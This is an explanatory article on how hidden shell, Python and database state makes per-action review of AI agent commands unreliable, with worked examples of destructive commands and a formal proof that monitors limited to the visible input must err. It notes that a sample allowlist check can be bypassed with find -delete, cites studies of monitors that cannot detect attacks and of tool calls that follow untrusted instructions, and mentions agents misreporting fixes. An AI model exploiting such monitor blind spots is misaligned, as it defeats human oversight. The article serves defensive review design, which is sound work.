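# Why reviewing agent actions one at a time fails when they act on hidden persistent state

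## What a reviewer is shown and what a session keeps

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing actions and reading their results. An action is one input that the agent submits for execution, such as a shell command, Python code or an SQL statement. Some actions delete files, leak passwords or change a live system, so many products hold an action until a reviewer, either a person or another model, allows or blocks it. Per-action review means judging each action separately.

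The text of an action often does not settle what the action will do, though per-action review presumes that it does. Shells, interpreters and databases keep state between inputs, so the same text can be harmless in one state and destructive in another. Hidden persistent state is whatever earlier events left behind that affects the next action and that the reviewer does not see.

### The agent loop

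A language model produces only text, so another program, called the harness, has to run things for it. Anthropic uses the word for the layer that gives a model its tools and manages what the model sees. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, is one example, and OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex runs. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list files. The harness executes each requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message instead. A single user request can involve hundreds of calls.

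Before executing anything, the harness checks each call the model requests against its rules and, if approval is required, waits for a reviewer's decision. In Claude Code, a reviewer who blocks an action can give a reason, which the harness passes to the model so that it can try something else. The reviewer isn't always the user, since recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions.

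An agent's actions usually run in one of three environments. The first is a shell, the program behind a terminal window. It reads a line such as `ls`, starts the program of that name and waits for the next line. Between lines it keeps a current directory, the folder that relative file names start from, and a set of environment variables, named strings that other programs can read.

A REPL (read–eval–print loop) is an interpreter that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. Python's interactive prompt and Jupyter notebooks are both REPLs. If one piece of code sets `path` to a test file and another sets it to the customer list, then `open(path, "w")` erases the contents of one or the other, depending on which piece ran last.

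A database session is an open connection to a database server. The server keeps settings for that connection and sometimes an unfinished transaction, which is a group of changes the client can still undo. The client can undo `DELETE FROM orders` if it ran inside an unfinished transaction, but not if the connection makes every statement permanent immediately.

### A prompt for `rm -rf build`

Suppose an agent is working on a web shop in the folder `shop`. The compiler writes its output to `shop/build`, which anyone can regenerate in a minute. A second `build` folder, `shop/packages/deploy/build`, holds deployment scripts that a colleague wrote by hand and has not yet saved to version control. The agent runs `cd packages/deploy`, which changes the current directory, to look at a configuration file. A dozen actions later, it wants a clean compile and submits `rm -rf build`, which deletes the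 folder `build` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent means to delete the compiler output, and the reviewer approves the command thinking it will do that. But the shell is still in `packages/deploy`, so the command deletes the deployment scripts.

The agent cannot detect the mistake from the output, because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, and with `-f` it also prints no error when the folder does not exist. The result is empty whether the command removed the compiler output, the scripts or nothing.

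Anthropic publishes an example of the prompt that Claude Code displays when it leaves the decision to the user. It shows a title, a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and a line stating that the command requires approval. The user can answer yes, yes with standing approval for similar commands, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. The example gives no information about the current directory, environment variables, or the files that the command will read or delete. For the web shop, the reviewer would see something like "Clean build output" above `rm -rf build`, and the description would honestly state what the agent intended.

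The reviewer would not have seen a prompt for the `cd` either. Claude Code treats a `cd` into a project folder as read-only and runs it without asking, which is reasonable because a `cd` on its own changes no files. The `cd` is still in the conversation, so a reviewer who scrolls back a dozen actions can work out where the shell is. The agent may also have lost track of the shell's location. Harnesses condense long conversations to fit the model's limits, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early on, so it could also lose an old `cd`.

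Anthropic guards against narrower forms of the problem. Claude Code shows a prompt when a command combines `cd`, which changes the directory, with `git`, the version-control program, because running `git` in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks (scripts that `git` starts by itself). It also shows a prompt when a command combines `cd` with writing output to a file, if it cannot determine which directory the file would land in. Both rules apply only within a single command. Under the rules as Anthropic documents them, a `cd` followed by a separate, read-only `git` command counts as two harmless actions.

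A prompt can include more than this. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for programs that put their own interface on Codex, defines an approval request with optional fields for the command, the current directory and a reason. Displaying the directory might well save the scripts, provided the reviewer reads that line and already knows what `packages/deploy/build` holds, since the request has no field for a folder's contents.

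### Persistence is a design choice

Whether a `cd` survives until the next action is up to whoever builds the harness, and current tools differ.

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, which developers build into their own harnesses, keeps one shell process alive across calls. The working directory, environment variables and any files are still there for the next command. In Anthropic's sample code, `cd /tmp && pwd` is followed by `pwd` alone, which prints the current directory and still gives `/tmp`. The model can request a restart, which clears the directory, the variables and any running processes. An ordinary request, however, contains only a command string, which is also all the sample safety check receives. The check compares the first word with a list of nine permitted programs and rejects common shell operators. It rejects `rm -rf build` but allows `find build -delete`, which removes the same folder,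 because `find` is on the list. Anthropic calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes" and recommends isolating the whole session in a container or a virtual machine.

By contrast, Claude Code's Bash tool runs each command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, so an environment variable set by one command is not available to the next. The current directory does carry over, as long as it stays inside the project or another folder the user has added. The `rm -rf build` accident can therefore still happen, because it depends on the current directory and not on environment variables. Users can turn off the carry-over so that every command starts in the project folder.

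When a `cd` leads out of the project, Claude Code resets the directory to the project folder and appends a notice of the reset to the result that the model reads. A reviewer who has seen the agent run `cd /tmp/scratch` and then reads `rm -rf build` would naturally assume that the agent is tidying up its scratch folder, but the command would run in the project folder, `shop`. Claude Code adds a similar notice when a command it has moved to the background contains a `cd`. Anthropic says this is to keep the model from acting on a directory change that did not happen. A reviewer can make the same error, and the published prompt has no place for the notice.

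Codex can include the working directory in the action itself. Its shell tool, as Bolin shows, starts new processes and has a field for the working directory, though only the command is compulsory. OpenAI's instructions to the model from October 2025, *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), require it to fill in that field on every call and to avoid `cd` unless absolutely necessary. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, a deliberately minimal agent for comparing language models, goes further and keeps no shell alive between actions, so each action is independent of the last. Its documentation presents this as an advantage for running actions rather than reviewing them, because independent actions are trivial to run in a sandbox and easy to run in large numbers.

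With fresh processes, the agent has to repeat its set-up and write longer commands. But the extra length helps a reviewer, since `cd packages/deploy && rm -rf build` shows which directory the deletion runs in.

Python tools vary in the same way, sometimes between versions of one product. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's machines. Each request gets a new container unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one, which works for up to 30 days after that container was created. In the August 2025 version, reusing a container restores its files. From the January 2026 version onward, it can also restore Python variables if the developer uses a feature that lets code in the container call the application's other tools. Whether `path` in `open(path, "w")` can still hold a value from an earlier request therefore depends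 on the tool's version, whether that feature is in use, and whether the developer passed back an identifier. None of these appears in the code under review. The agent can be wrong about this too, as Anthropic warns that a model with access to two separate environments sometimes acts as if they shared state.

### Four places where state lives

How much it helps to run each command in a fresh process depends on where the state is stored, and there are four places to check.

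Session memory holds the current directory, environment variables, an interpreter's variables and a database connection's open transaction. It disappears when the process or connection ends.

Workspace files are the files the agent works on, including the scripts and configuration that its commands use. The command in Anthropic's example prompt is `npm test`, which runs whatever command is listed under `test` in the project file `package.json`. If the agent has rewritten that entry, the prompt still looks the same as before.

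Other people and programs change remote and shared systems, such as databases, web services and deployed software, while the agent works, so even a complete record of the agent's own actions would not show the systems' present state. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before editing them so that a user can go back, but Anthropic notes that snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems and relies on permission modes and rules for those. Review therefore matters most for actions on remote systems, whose state is also the hardest for a reviewer to see.

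Where data came from is harder to point at, because different histories can leave identical bytes on the disk. Say `shop/build` contains three scripts. Deleting them is routine cleanup if the compiler wrote them, but it loses work if the colleague put them there this morning. The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, depends on this distinction. It forbids the model to revert existing changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks, on the grounds that those changes are the user's. To apply that rule to a command that restores an old version of `checkout.js`, a reviewer has to know who last changed the file. The command does not include that person's name, and neither do changes that have not been committed to version control.

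Running each command in a fresh process clears session memory but leaves the other three places unchanged. `rm -rf build` then always runs from the same folder, which would have prevented the accident in `packages/deploy`. It would still delete the colleague's scripts if they were in `shop/build`. Files can also restore session memory. When a session starts, Claude Code reads the user's shell startup file and applies its shortcuts and functions to every later command. A user can also specify a script that makes environment variables persist. A background command, such as a development server, may keep running while later commands start and finish.

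### Actions that declare their own effect

Per-action review works when the reviewer can see an action's effect in the action itself, and a file edit is the clearest case. OpenAI specifies that a file change in Codex includes a list of paths, each with the kind of change and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. Claude Code's Edit tool takes a passage of existing text and its replacement. Anthropic says the edit succeeds only if the old passage matches text in the file exactly, including spaces, and appears there only once.

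The file may have changed since the agent last read it, but if the passage to be replaced has changed, the match fails and the file stays as it is. So a change to the file can block the edit that the reviewer read, without turning it into a different one. The `replace_all` option loosens this guarantee because it changes every occurrence of the passage, and the number of occurrences depends on the file. Claude Code also protects the path. It refuses to edit a file through a symbolic link (a file name that stands for another file), and when it opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads where it did at the permission check. `rm -rf build` has no such conditions, and its `-f` flag suppresses confirmation prompts and errors about missing files.

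A shell command can show a reviewer part of what it will affect. `rm -rf /home/ana/shop/build` gives the full path of the folder it deletes, but does not list what is inside. In its recommended prompt, OpenAI instructs the model to avoid raw shell commands wherever a dedicated tool exists, and to try its patch tool first for edits to a single file. The prompt does not mention review as a reason, but an agent that follows it submits more actions that a reviewer can judge by reading.

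A declared file edit covers only the file's text. When an agent edits the `test` entry in `package.json`, the reviewer sees which words will change on disk, and may or may not ask what the new entry does when it runs. When the agent later asks to run the tests, the approval prompt shows `npm test`, just as it did before the edit.

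## How stored state changes the effect of a shell, REPL or database input

Most inputs to a shell, a Python interpreter or a database consist largely of names, such as `npm` and `test` in `npm test`. When the input runs, the environment looks up what each name refers to, which depends on earlier events.

### What a shell does with a line

Bash, the shell behind Anthropic's Bash tool, replaces aliases in a command, expands variables and wildcards, works out what the first word refers to, and then runs the command.

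An alias is a word that Bash replaces with longer text. Many people alias `rm` to `rm -i`, which prompts before every deletion, so they may read `rm *.log` and expect a prompt. But by default, Bash ignores aliases when another program sends it commands through a pipe. Anthropic's sample code runs Bash this way, so there `rm *.log` deletes the files without prompting.

Next, Bash replaces `$OUT` with the value of the variable `OUT`, or with nothing if the variable has no value. If `OUT` holds `old build`, then `rm -rf $OUT` deletes two items, `old` and `build`, whereas `rm -rf "$OUT"` deletes a single item named `old build`. Bash also replaces a wildcard such as `*.log` with the names that match at that moment. `rm` receives only the finished list, which includes any matching file that a colleague added a second earlier.

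*Command Search and Execution*, a section of GNU's Bash manual, describes how Bash interprets the first word of a command. If the word contains no slash, Bash first looks for a function with that name, which is a group of commands someone has defined in the session. It then looks for a builtin, a command such as `cd` that is part of Bash itself, and finally for a program file in the folders listed in the variable `PATH`. Bash runs the first match, so a function called `deploy` takes precedence over a program called `deploy`. If the word contains a slash, Bash skips the search. `/usr/bin/rm` always refers to the file at that location, but the file that `./deploy` refers to depends on the current directory.

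Bash stores the location of each program it finds and searches again only if it has no stored location. Suppose the agent runs `deploy` from `/usr/local/bin` and then installs a corrected version in `/home/ana/bin`, which comes earlier in `PATH`. The open session keeps running the old version, while a new session would run the corrected one. Even a misspelled command can run code, because when the search fails, Bash runs the function `command_not_found_handle` if one is defined, passing it the original command and arguments.

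*Shell search PATH* explains that the programs a shell starts usually inherit its `PATH`. A change to `PATH` can therefore also affect the commands inside a script that the agent runs later. LinuxTeck's *Bash Command Hierarchy & PATH Explained* recommends using `type -a` to find everything a word could run, because `which` searches only `PATH` and misses aliases, functions and builtins.

A command's effect also depends on the state of the file system when the program runs. If `build` is a symbolic link to a folder that several projects share, `rm -rf build` deletes only the link, but `rm -rf build/*` deletes the shared files, because Bash follows the link when it expands the wildcard. If `build` is an ordinary folder, both commands delete only the compiler output.

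Many programs also take instructions from files. `make clean` runs the commands listed under `clean` in the current directory's `Makefile`. Those commands can use environment variables, so the effect may depend on the directory, the `Makefile` and an `export` command run an hour earlier. If the directory contains a file named `clean`, `make` may treat the job as already done and run nothing.

### The same deletion before and after a restart

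In the web shop, the agent sets `OUT` to `/home/ana/shop/build` at the start of the session. Later it submits this line to empty the folder:

`rm -rf "$OUT"/*`

Bash finds no alias for `rm`. It expands `"$OUT"/*` to `/home/ana/shop/build/*`, and then to the names of everything in that folder, say `/home/ana/shop/build/app.js` and `/home/ana/shop/build/style.css`. It finds no function or builtin called `rm`, so it searches `PATH` and runs `/usr/bin/rm` with the two names, which deletes two files of compiler output.

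Suppose another command hangs before the agent submits the line. Anthropic advises developers to set a time limit for every command and to restart the shell when a command exceeds it. The new shell has none of the old variables. The sample code notifies the model of the timeout but not the restart, so the agent has no reason to think `OUT` is gone.

The agent submits the same line, and Bash again finds no alias. It replaces `$OUT` with nothing, leaving `/*`, which it expands to `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and every other folder at the top of the file system. It then runs the same `/usr/bin/rm`, which deletes everything in those folders that the user has permission to delete, including all of `/home/ana/shop`. GNU `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself, but that protection does not apply because `/` is not one of its arguments.

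Writing the command as `rm -rf "${OUT:?}"/*` would have prevented this, because the added `:?` makes Bash stop with an error if `OUT` is unset or empty. The command then checks some of the state it depends on, much as a file edit does when it quotes the passage it replaces. The check doesn't help if `OUT` holds the wrong folder.

### Names, objects and imports in Python

One object in a Python session can have several names. `backup = orders` gives the list of orders a second name but makes no copy, so `orders.clear()` also empties `backup`. If the agent had written `backup = list(orders)`, `backup` would still contain the orders.

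The effect of an import also depends on earlier inputs. According to Python's *The import system*, an `import` statement first checks `sys.modules`, a table of loaded modules, and ends the search if the module is there. The code in a module's file therefore normally runs only on the first import. Importing `parent.one` also runs the set-up file of `parent` if `parent` is not already loaded.

A reviewer can read both a command and the file it depends on and still approve a harmful action. Suppose `cleanup.py` is meant to delete old customer exports but has a bug that makes it delete the current ones too. The agent has already imported the module when it notices the bug and submits an edit to the file. The reviewer reads the diff, agrees that it fixes the bug and approves it. The agent then submits `import cleanup; cleanup.run()`, which the reviewer also approves. Python finds `cleanup` in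 `sys.modules` and runs the old code, which deletes the current exports. In a new session, the same command would have run the corrected code.

Real Python, a tutorial site, warns learners that changes to a file do not show up on a second import, and points them to `importlib.reload`, which runs the module's code again. Even after a reload, if the agent imported the function earlier with `from cleanup import run`, the name `run` still refers to the old version. Checking the source can also mislead, because `inspect.getsource(cleanup.run)` reads it from the disk and can display the corrected text for a function that still has the bug.

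A Jupyter notebook is a document made of code cells, which the user can run in any order in a single Python session that keeps the results. *Plainbook* (2026) points out that the session's state depends on the order in which the cells ran, not their order on the page, and that the effects of a deleted cell persist. Notebook researchers call this "hidden state".

*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates three ways hidden state arises, using a variable `co` that starts at 0. If the user runs `co += 1` twice, the page shows one addition but the value is 2. If the user runs `co += 1` and then changes the text to `co += 2` without running it again, the value is 1. If the user runs `co += 1` and deletes the cell, the value is also 1, although the page no longer shows any addition. The third case can also occur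 in an agent's session when the harness condenses the conversation, because the code drops out of view but its effects remain.

### The same calibration on raw and corrected data

Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBook*, give an example that makes a good pair. A scientist loads air-quality readings into a table called `df`, with the concentration of fine particles in the column `pm25`. The sensor needs calibrating, so the scientist adds a cell that multiplies the readings by 1.8, and later revises the factor to 1.85. The revised cell amounts to this:

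`df["pm25"] = df["pm25"] * 1.85`

If a raw reading is 10 and the scientist has just loaded the data, Python reads 10 from the column in `df`, multiplies it by 1.85 and stores 18.5, the intended value. If the cell has already run with the old factor, the column now holds 18, so Python multiplies that by 1.85 and stores 33.3. Python prints nothing in either case. In the second case, the chart shows air in the unhealthy range, and redrawing it does not help because the table itself is wrong.

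Writing the result to a new column fixes the problem. `df["pm25_cal"] = df["pm25"] * 1.85` gives 18.5 no matter how many times it runs, as long as nothing else changes `pm25`.

Freund and colleagues turn this into a general rule. For cell number i, let Rᵢ be the set of variables and table columns that it reads from the session, and Wᵢ the set that it writes. The cell passes if it meets four conditions:

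- Rᵢ ∩ Wᵢ is empty, so the cell does not overwrite its own input.
- Some cell above it has written everything in Rᵢ.
- No cell below it writes anything in Rᵢ.
- It writes nothing that a cell above it reads.

The calibration cell fails the first condition. The team gave a computer-checked proof that if every cell passes and is up to date, the notebook shows the same results as a clean run from top to bottom.

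FlowBook, their tool, works out Rᵢ and Wᵢ by running the cell rather than analyzing its text. It records what the code reads, compares the data before and after, and restores the earlier data if the cell has broken a rule. *Plainbook* is stricter and always runs cells in page order from an empty state. Each result therefore depends only on the visible code, but re-running everything after an edit can take minutes or hours when the data is large.

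### How common hidden state is in notebooks

Millions of notebooks are public, but nobody has a comparable collection of agent sessions to study. Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and kept 1,159,166 after removing duplicates and invalid files. They tried to run the 863,878 Python notebooks whose cells had an unambiguous order. Only 24.11% finished without an error, and 4.03% produced the results saved in the file.

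Hidden state explains only part of this. Missing packages stopped 29.23% of the runs, and missing or unreadable files stopped another 12.59%. The error closest to hidden state is Python's `NameError`, raised when code uses an undefined name, which stopped 14.53%. The method may have caused some of those, because the team followed the recorded order and left out cells that the author had not run. The comparison of results was also strict, but when the team later ignored trivial differences such as dates and memory addresses, the share with matching results rose only to about 15% in the most favorable set-up.

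Jupyter numbers each execution, and gaps or disorder in the numbers can also hint at hidden state. Among notebooks with an unambiguous execution order, 36.36% had cells out of order and 76.90% skipped at least one number, which means that the page no longer shows every execution. A gap does not prove that the session holds hidden state, because the missing execution may have changed nothing. Rerunning all the cells without restarting also leaves a gap at the beginning, but 66.08% of the notebooks had gaps even when those at the beginning were ignored.

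Later studies found similar or lower success rates for running notebooks. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) adapted the same code for notebooks that accompany research papers. Of the 10,388 notebooks whose listed packages could be installed, 1,203 (12%) ran without errors and 879 (8%) gave identical results. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) followed up on 443 notebooks by rebuilding the software environment in containers. This fixed two thirds of the earlier failures from missing packages, but 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced their outputs poorly. The researchers attribute this mostly to remaining errors and randomness, and do not count hidden state separately.

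One large study suggests that undefined names are rare. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, ran 42,546 notebooks from GitHub projects with at least four stars. Only 18.5% ran without changes, but `NameError` affected just 0.9%. They attribute the contrast with Pimentel and colleagues' results to better upkeep of popular notebooks. That may be right, although a notebook that stops at a missing package never reaches an undefined name further down. They also describe a tutorial that calls `softmax()`, a function that no cell defines. Because its saved output is valid, they conclude that the tutorial author's session still held a definition that the notebook no longer contained.

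The most direct evidence comes from Freund and colleagues, because they chose 61 notebooks that already ran without errors, so missing packages and files could not confuse the result. They ran each notebook, all from competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, from top to bottom and found that 203 of the 999 cells, in 48 notebooks, broke the rules above. They then re-ran cells without changing the code. For 126 of the 203, this changed the output or the data. The cell's own output changed in 83 cases, or about one in twelve of all the cells. The other 43 changed the data without changing any output, so neither an agent nor a reviewer would notice at the time.

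People wrote these notebooks, and agents may re-run code more or less often than people do. But agents have a common reason to re-run code, which is that a cell failed halfway. The natural response is to fix the faulty line and submit the whole cell again, so the lines above the error run twice.

### Which table a database statement reaches

An SQL statement such as `DELETE FROM orders` names a table but not the database that holds it. *Schemas*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL database manual, explains that a connection can reach only one database, which the client specifies when it connects. Client programs often take the server's address from environment variables such as `PGHOST`, so an `export` in the shell can determine which database the next connection reaches. If the test database is a copy of the live one, every statement that works on the test database will also run on the live one.

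Within a database, tables belong to schemas, which resemble folders. The name `public.orders` specifies both the schema and the table, but most statements name only the table. PostgreSQL then searches a list of schemas, called the search path, in order and uses the first table with a matching name. By default, the list contains a schema named after the current user, if one exists, and then `public`.

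Suppose the agent connects as `ana`, and a colleague has made a schema called `ana` containing a practice copy of `orders`. `DELETE FROM orders` empties the practice copy. If the colleague then removes the copy, the same statement empties `public.orders`, although nobody has touched the agent's session. The PostgreSQL documentation warns that users who can create tables in a shared schema can change the behavior of other people's queries, by accident or on purpose.

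Within a database session, `SET search_path` replaces the list of schemas searched. `SET ROLE` switches the current role, the account whose permissions apply, which can change which schema comes first in the default list. On tables with row-level security, the role also determines which rows a `DELETE` statement can delete.

Temporary tables belong to a single session and disappear when it ends. PostgreSQL searches them before any other schema unless the search path places them elsewhere, according to the documentation reproduced on postgresqlco.nf. A test script from Apache checks this by creating a permanent table called `whereami` that contains "public" and a temporary table of the same name that contains "temp", then reading from `whereami` without giving a schema. According to a comment in the script, the temporary schema should come first.

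A cautious agent might use this to experiment safely. It runs `CREATE TEMP TABLE orders AS SELECT * FROM orders` to make a temporary copy, then tests `DELETE FROM orders` on it. If the connection drops and the client reconnects, the temporary table is gone, and the next `DELETE FROM orders` empties the real table. As in the shell example, the danger comes from losing state, so clearing a session does not necessarily make the next action safer.

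The database can also hold instructions that run when data changes. A trigger is a stored procedure that PostgreSQL runs on an event such as a deletion, perhaps to write a log entry or update a stock count. A table of order items may also refer to `orders` with a rule that deletes an order's items along with the order. PostgreSQL's reply to the `DELETE` counts only the orders, so even afterwards the agent may not learn that the items were deleted.

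### The same `DELETE` with and without an open transaction

An agent submits `DELETE FROM orders` in two database sessions, and in each the `orders` table has 1,200 rows. In one session, an earlier `BEGIN` opened a transaction. The other session is in autocommit mode, so the database makes each successful statement permanent immediately.

| Step | Open transaction | Autocommit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits `DELETE FROM orders` | PostgreSQL marks the rows as deleted and keeps the transaction open | PostgreSQL starts a transaction for this statement, marks the rows as deleted and commits |
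| Reply to the agent | `DELETE 1200` | `DELETE 1200` |
| The agent counts the rows | 0 | 0 |
| Another connection counts the rows | 1,200 | 0 |
| The agent submits `ROLLBACK` | PostgreSQL discards the deletion | PostgreSQL warns that no transaction is in progress |
| Rows at the end | 1,200 | 0 |

The agent gets the same reply and the same count in both sessions. The difference appears only when the agent tries to roll back the deletion, which under autocommit has already been committed.

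An agent can end up in either session without choosing it. PostgreSQL's command-line client, `psql`, uses autocommit unless the user turns it off. Psycopg, a common Python library for PostgreSQL, opens a transaction before the first statement and normally leaves it open until the program commits. An agent that moves from a Python script to `psql` loses the chance to undo mistakes by rolling back. One that moves from `psql` to a script may report that it has corrected records, but the corrections are lost if the script ends without committing.

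In an open transaction, a later `COMMIT` makes all the pending changes permanent, but the text of the command doesn't list them.

### Read-only queries for each item of state

A reviewer or a harness can look up most of this state before a command runs, using the queries in the table below. Most of these queries have to run in the agent's own session, because a new shell or connection has its own directory, variables or role. But the query for an open transaction works best from a second connection, because Psycopg may open a transaction just to run the query. `make -n` prints commands without running them, except for any lines the `Makefile` marks to run anyway.

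The queries show current values but not how they were produced. Printing `df["pm25"]` would show 33.3, a plausible reading, so a reviewer would need the raw data or the history to see that the session had applied two corrections.

| Item of state | What sets it | What it changes | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shell** | | | |
| Current directory | `cd`, a restart | Which files relative names refer to | `pwd -P` |
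| Variable | `export`, startup files, a restart | The text that replaces `$OUT` | `declare -p OUT` |
| Aliases, functions and `PATH` | Startup files, earlier commands | What a command word can run | `type -a deploy` |
| Remembered program location | An earlier run of the program | Which installed copy runs | `type deploy` |
| Files that match a wildcard | Anyone who adds or removes files | The list that the command receives | `printf '%s\n' "$OUT"/*` |
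| Symbolic link | `ln -s` | The folder that a path leads to | `readlink -f build` |
| `Makefile` | File edits, a change of branch | The commands behind `make clean` | `make -n clean` |
| **Python** | | | |
| Value of a name | Any earlier assignment or change in place | What the code reads or overwrites | `print(repr(path))` |
| Shared object | `backup = orders` | Whether a change affects both names | `backup is orders` |
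| Loaded module | The first `import` | Whether `import` runs the file's code | `"cleanup" in sys.modules` |
| Order of execution | Running, editing or deleting cells | The values that later cells start from | `%history -n` in Jupyter |
| **PostgreSQL** | | | |
| Server and database | Connection settings, `PGHOST` | Which data the statement reaches | `SELECT current_database(), inet_server_addr();` |
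| Search path and temporary tables | `SET search_path`, `CREATE TEMP TABLE`, a reconnection | Which table `orders` refers to | `SELECT relnamespace::regnamespace FROM pg_class WHERE oid = 'orders'::regclass;` |
| Current role | Login, `SET ROLE` | Permissions, visible rows, the default schema | `SELECT session_user, current_user;` |
| Open transaction | `BEGIN`, the client's defaults | Whether `ROLLBACK` can undo a change | `SELECT pid, state FROM pg_stat_activity;` |
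| Triggers | `CREATE TRIGGER`, rules between tables | Further changes that follow the statement | `SELECT tgname FROM pg_trigger WHERE tgrelid = 'orders'::regclass;` |

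## Why a verdict based on the visible input must sometimes be wrong

Suppose two situations look identical to a reviewer, but the command is harmful in only one of them. Whatever the reviewer decides, the decision is wrong in one of the two. A small formal model makes this precise and quantifies how much the reviewer loses by lacking the hidden information.

### States, actions and views

Let *s* be the state, meaning everything an action's effect depends on, such as the current directory, files and open database connections. Let *a* be an action. Running *a* in *s* produces the state T(s, a). The harm h(s, a) is 1 if running *a* in *s* does something the user would not have accepted, and 0 otherwise.

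In the web shop example, `cd packages/deploy` is harmless (h = 0), but it changes the shell's state, through T, so that `rm -rf build` becomes harmful (h = 1). An action can therefore pass any test of its own harm and still make a later action dangerous.

The reviewer judges from a view, v(s, a), which is whatever the harness displays. In Claude Code's published example, the view is a title, a description and the command. It could also include the current directory or the whole conversation. The reviewer's rule gives each view a probability of blocking the action, because a model or a tired person may respond differently to the same view.

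A rule that never errs exists only if harm is the same in all cases that share a view:

whenever v(s, a) = v(s′, a′), also h(s, a) = h(s′, a′).

If two cases have the same view but only one is harmful, a rule that depends only on the view blocks both with the same probability. To avoid errors, that probability would have to be 1 for the harmful case and 0 for the harmless one, which is impossible. Conversely, if the cases that share a view are always all harmful or all harmless, a rule that blocks only the views whose cases are harmful makes no errors. This shows only that a perfect rule exists, and finding it may be hard or even impossible.

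The proof holds however capable the reviewer is. A stronger model can draw better conclusions from the visible input, but it can't distinguish between two cases where that input is identical.

A monitor needs only a partial view of the state if the action never does more than the request shows. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes this condition as Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), where Eff(S, a) is the set of effects that action a produces in state S, and Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor can verify from the request. A file edit meets this condition for the text of the file, but `npm test` does not.

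The same proof applies to records other than commands. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider an agent that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The price, seller, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credentials. Because a harmless machine could have come with the same transaction record, they prove that no monitor limited to that record can reliably decide whether the agent may use what it bought.

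### A dangerous case and its safe twin

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two workspaces in which an agent receives the same user request and submits the same command, `make clean && make`. The `Makefile` deletes only the folder `build` in the first workspace, but deletes the source code and the repository's history in the second. The first case is the "safe twin" of the second, meaning a test case with the same request and command but a state in which the command does no damage.

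Suppose a reviewer sees only the request and the command, and blocks the command with probability b. This probability is the same for the dangerous case and its safe twin, because the two look identical to the reviewer. The miss rate, the chance of allowing the dangerous case, is therefore 1 − b, and the false-block rate, the chance of blocking the safe twin, is b. The two rates add up to 1 for every value of b.

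A stricter reviewer has a higher b, which lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate by the same amount. Catching 95% of the dangerous commands means blocking 95% of their harmless twins. b may differ from one pair to the next, but the average miss rate and the average false-block rate still add up to 1. The text-only reviewers that Wu, Chen and colleagues tested came close to this pattern, tending to block both members of a pair or neither.

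Adding reviewers who see the same input doesn't help, because a vote among five of them is just another rule with its own b. Watching the same view for longer doesn't help either. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider monitors that follow an agent over many rounds of work. They prove that if everything the monitor sees has the same probability distribution during an attack as during normal work, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever its capacity. Storing those observations for longer doesn't change this, but one additional piece of evidence that differs between the two cases can allow perfect detection.

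The reviewer must also be able to use the evidence. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) built 123 pairs of tool calls with identical text. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction from untrusted tool output. A reviewer that sees only the call must score 50% at picking the unauthorized one. When Ray supplied the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.7%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%. These models were small, so the results show that the ability to use context varies between models, but they don't measure how well current reviewers perform.

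### What the missing information is worth

Outside a set of matched test cases, dangerous states are usually rarer than safe ones, and allowing a harmful action usually does more damage than blocking a safe one. Suppose that 2% of the cases with the same visible input are harmful, and that the loss is 1,000 for each harmful action allowed, 5 for each safe action blocked and zero for each harmful action blocked. The units could be dollars or minutes of work.

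Allowing the action causes an average loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Blocking it causes an average loss of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9. The reviewer should therefore block it, even though the block will be needless 98% of the time. A perfect check of the state would remove both kinds of error, so it is worth up to 4.9 per action.

In general, if p is the chance of harm, C the cost of harm and c the cost of a needless block, the expected cost is pC for allowing the action and (1 − p)c for blocking it. Blocking is cheaper when p is above c/(C + c), which is about 0.5% with these costs. A perfect check is worth the lower of the two expected costs.

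| Chance of harm | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 2% | 20.00 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 50% | 500.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The check is most useful near the 0.5% threshold, where the reviewer has the least reason to prefer either verdict, and less useful when the visible input already makes the answer fairly clear. To use the table, the reviewer also needs to estimate p, how often the shell is in the wrong folder, and can't do that from the text of `rm -rf build`.

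Real checks are imperfect. If a check in the 2% case never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful state in twenty, a reviewer who allows whatever passes it has an average loss of 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 1. That is 3.9 less than the average loss from blocking everything.

If the check misses a quarter of the harmful states, the same calculation gives a loss of 5, slightly more than the 4.9 for blocking everything. The reviewer should then block the action even after a clean result, so the check doesn't improve the decision, even though it catches three quarters of the harmful states.

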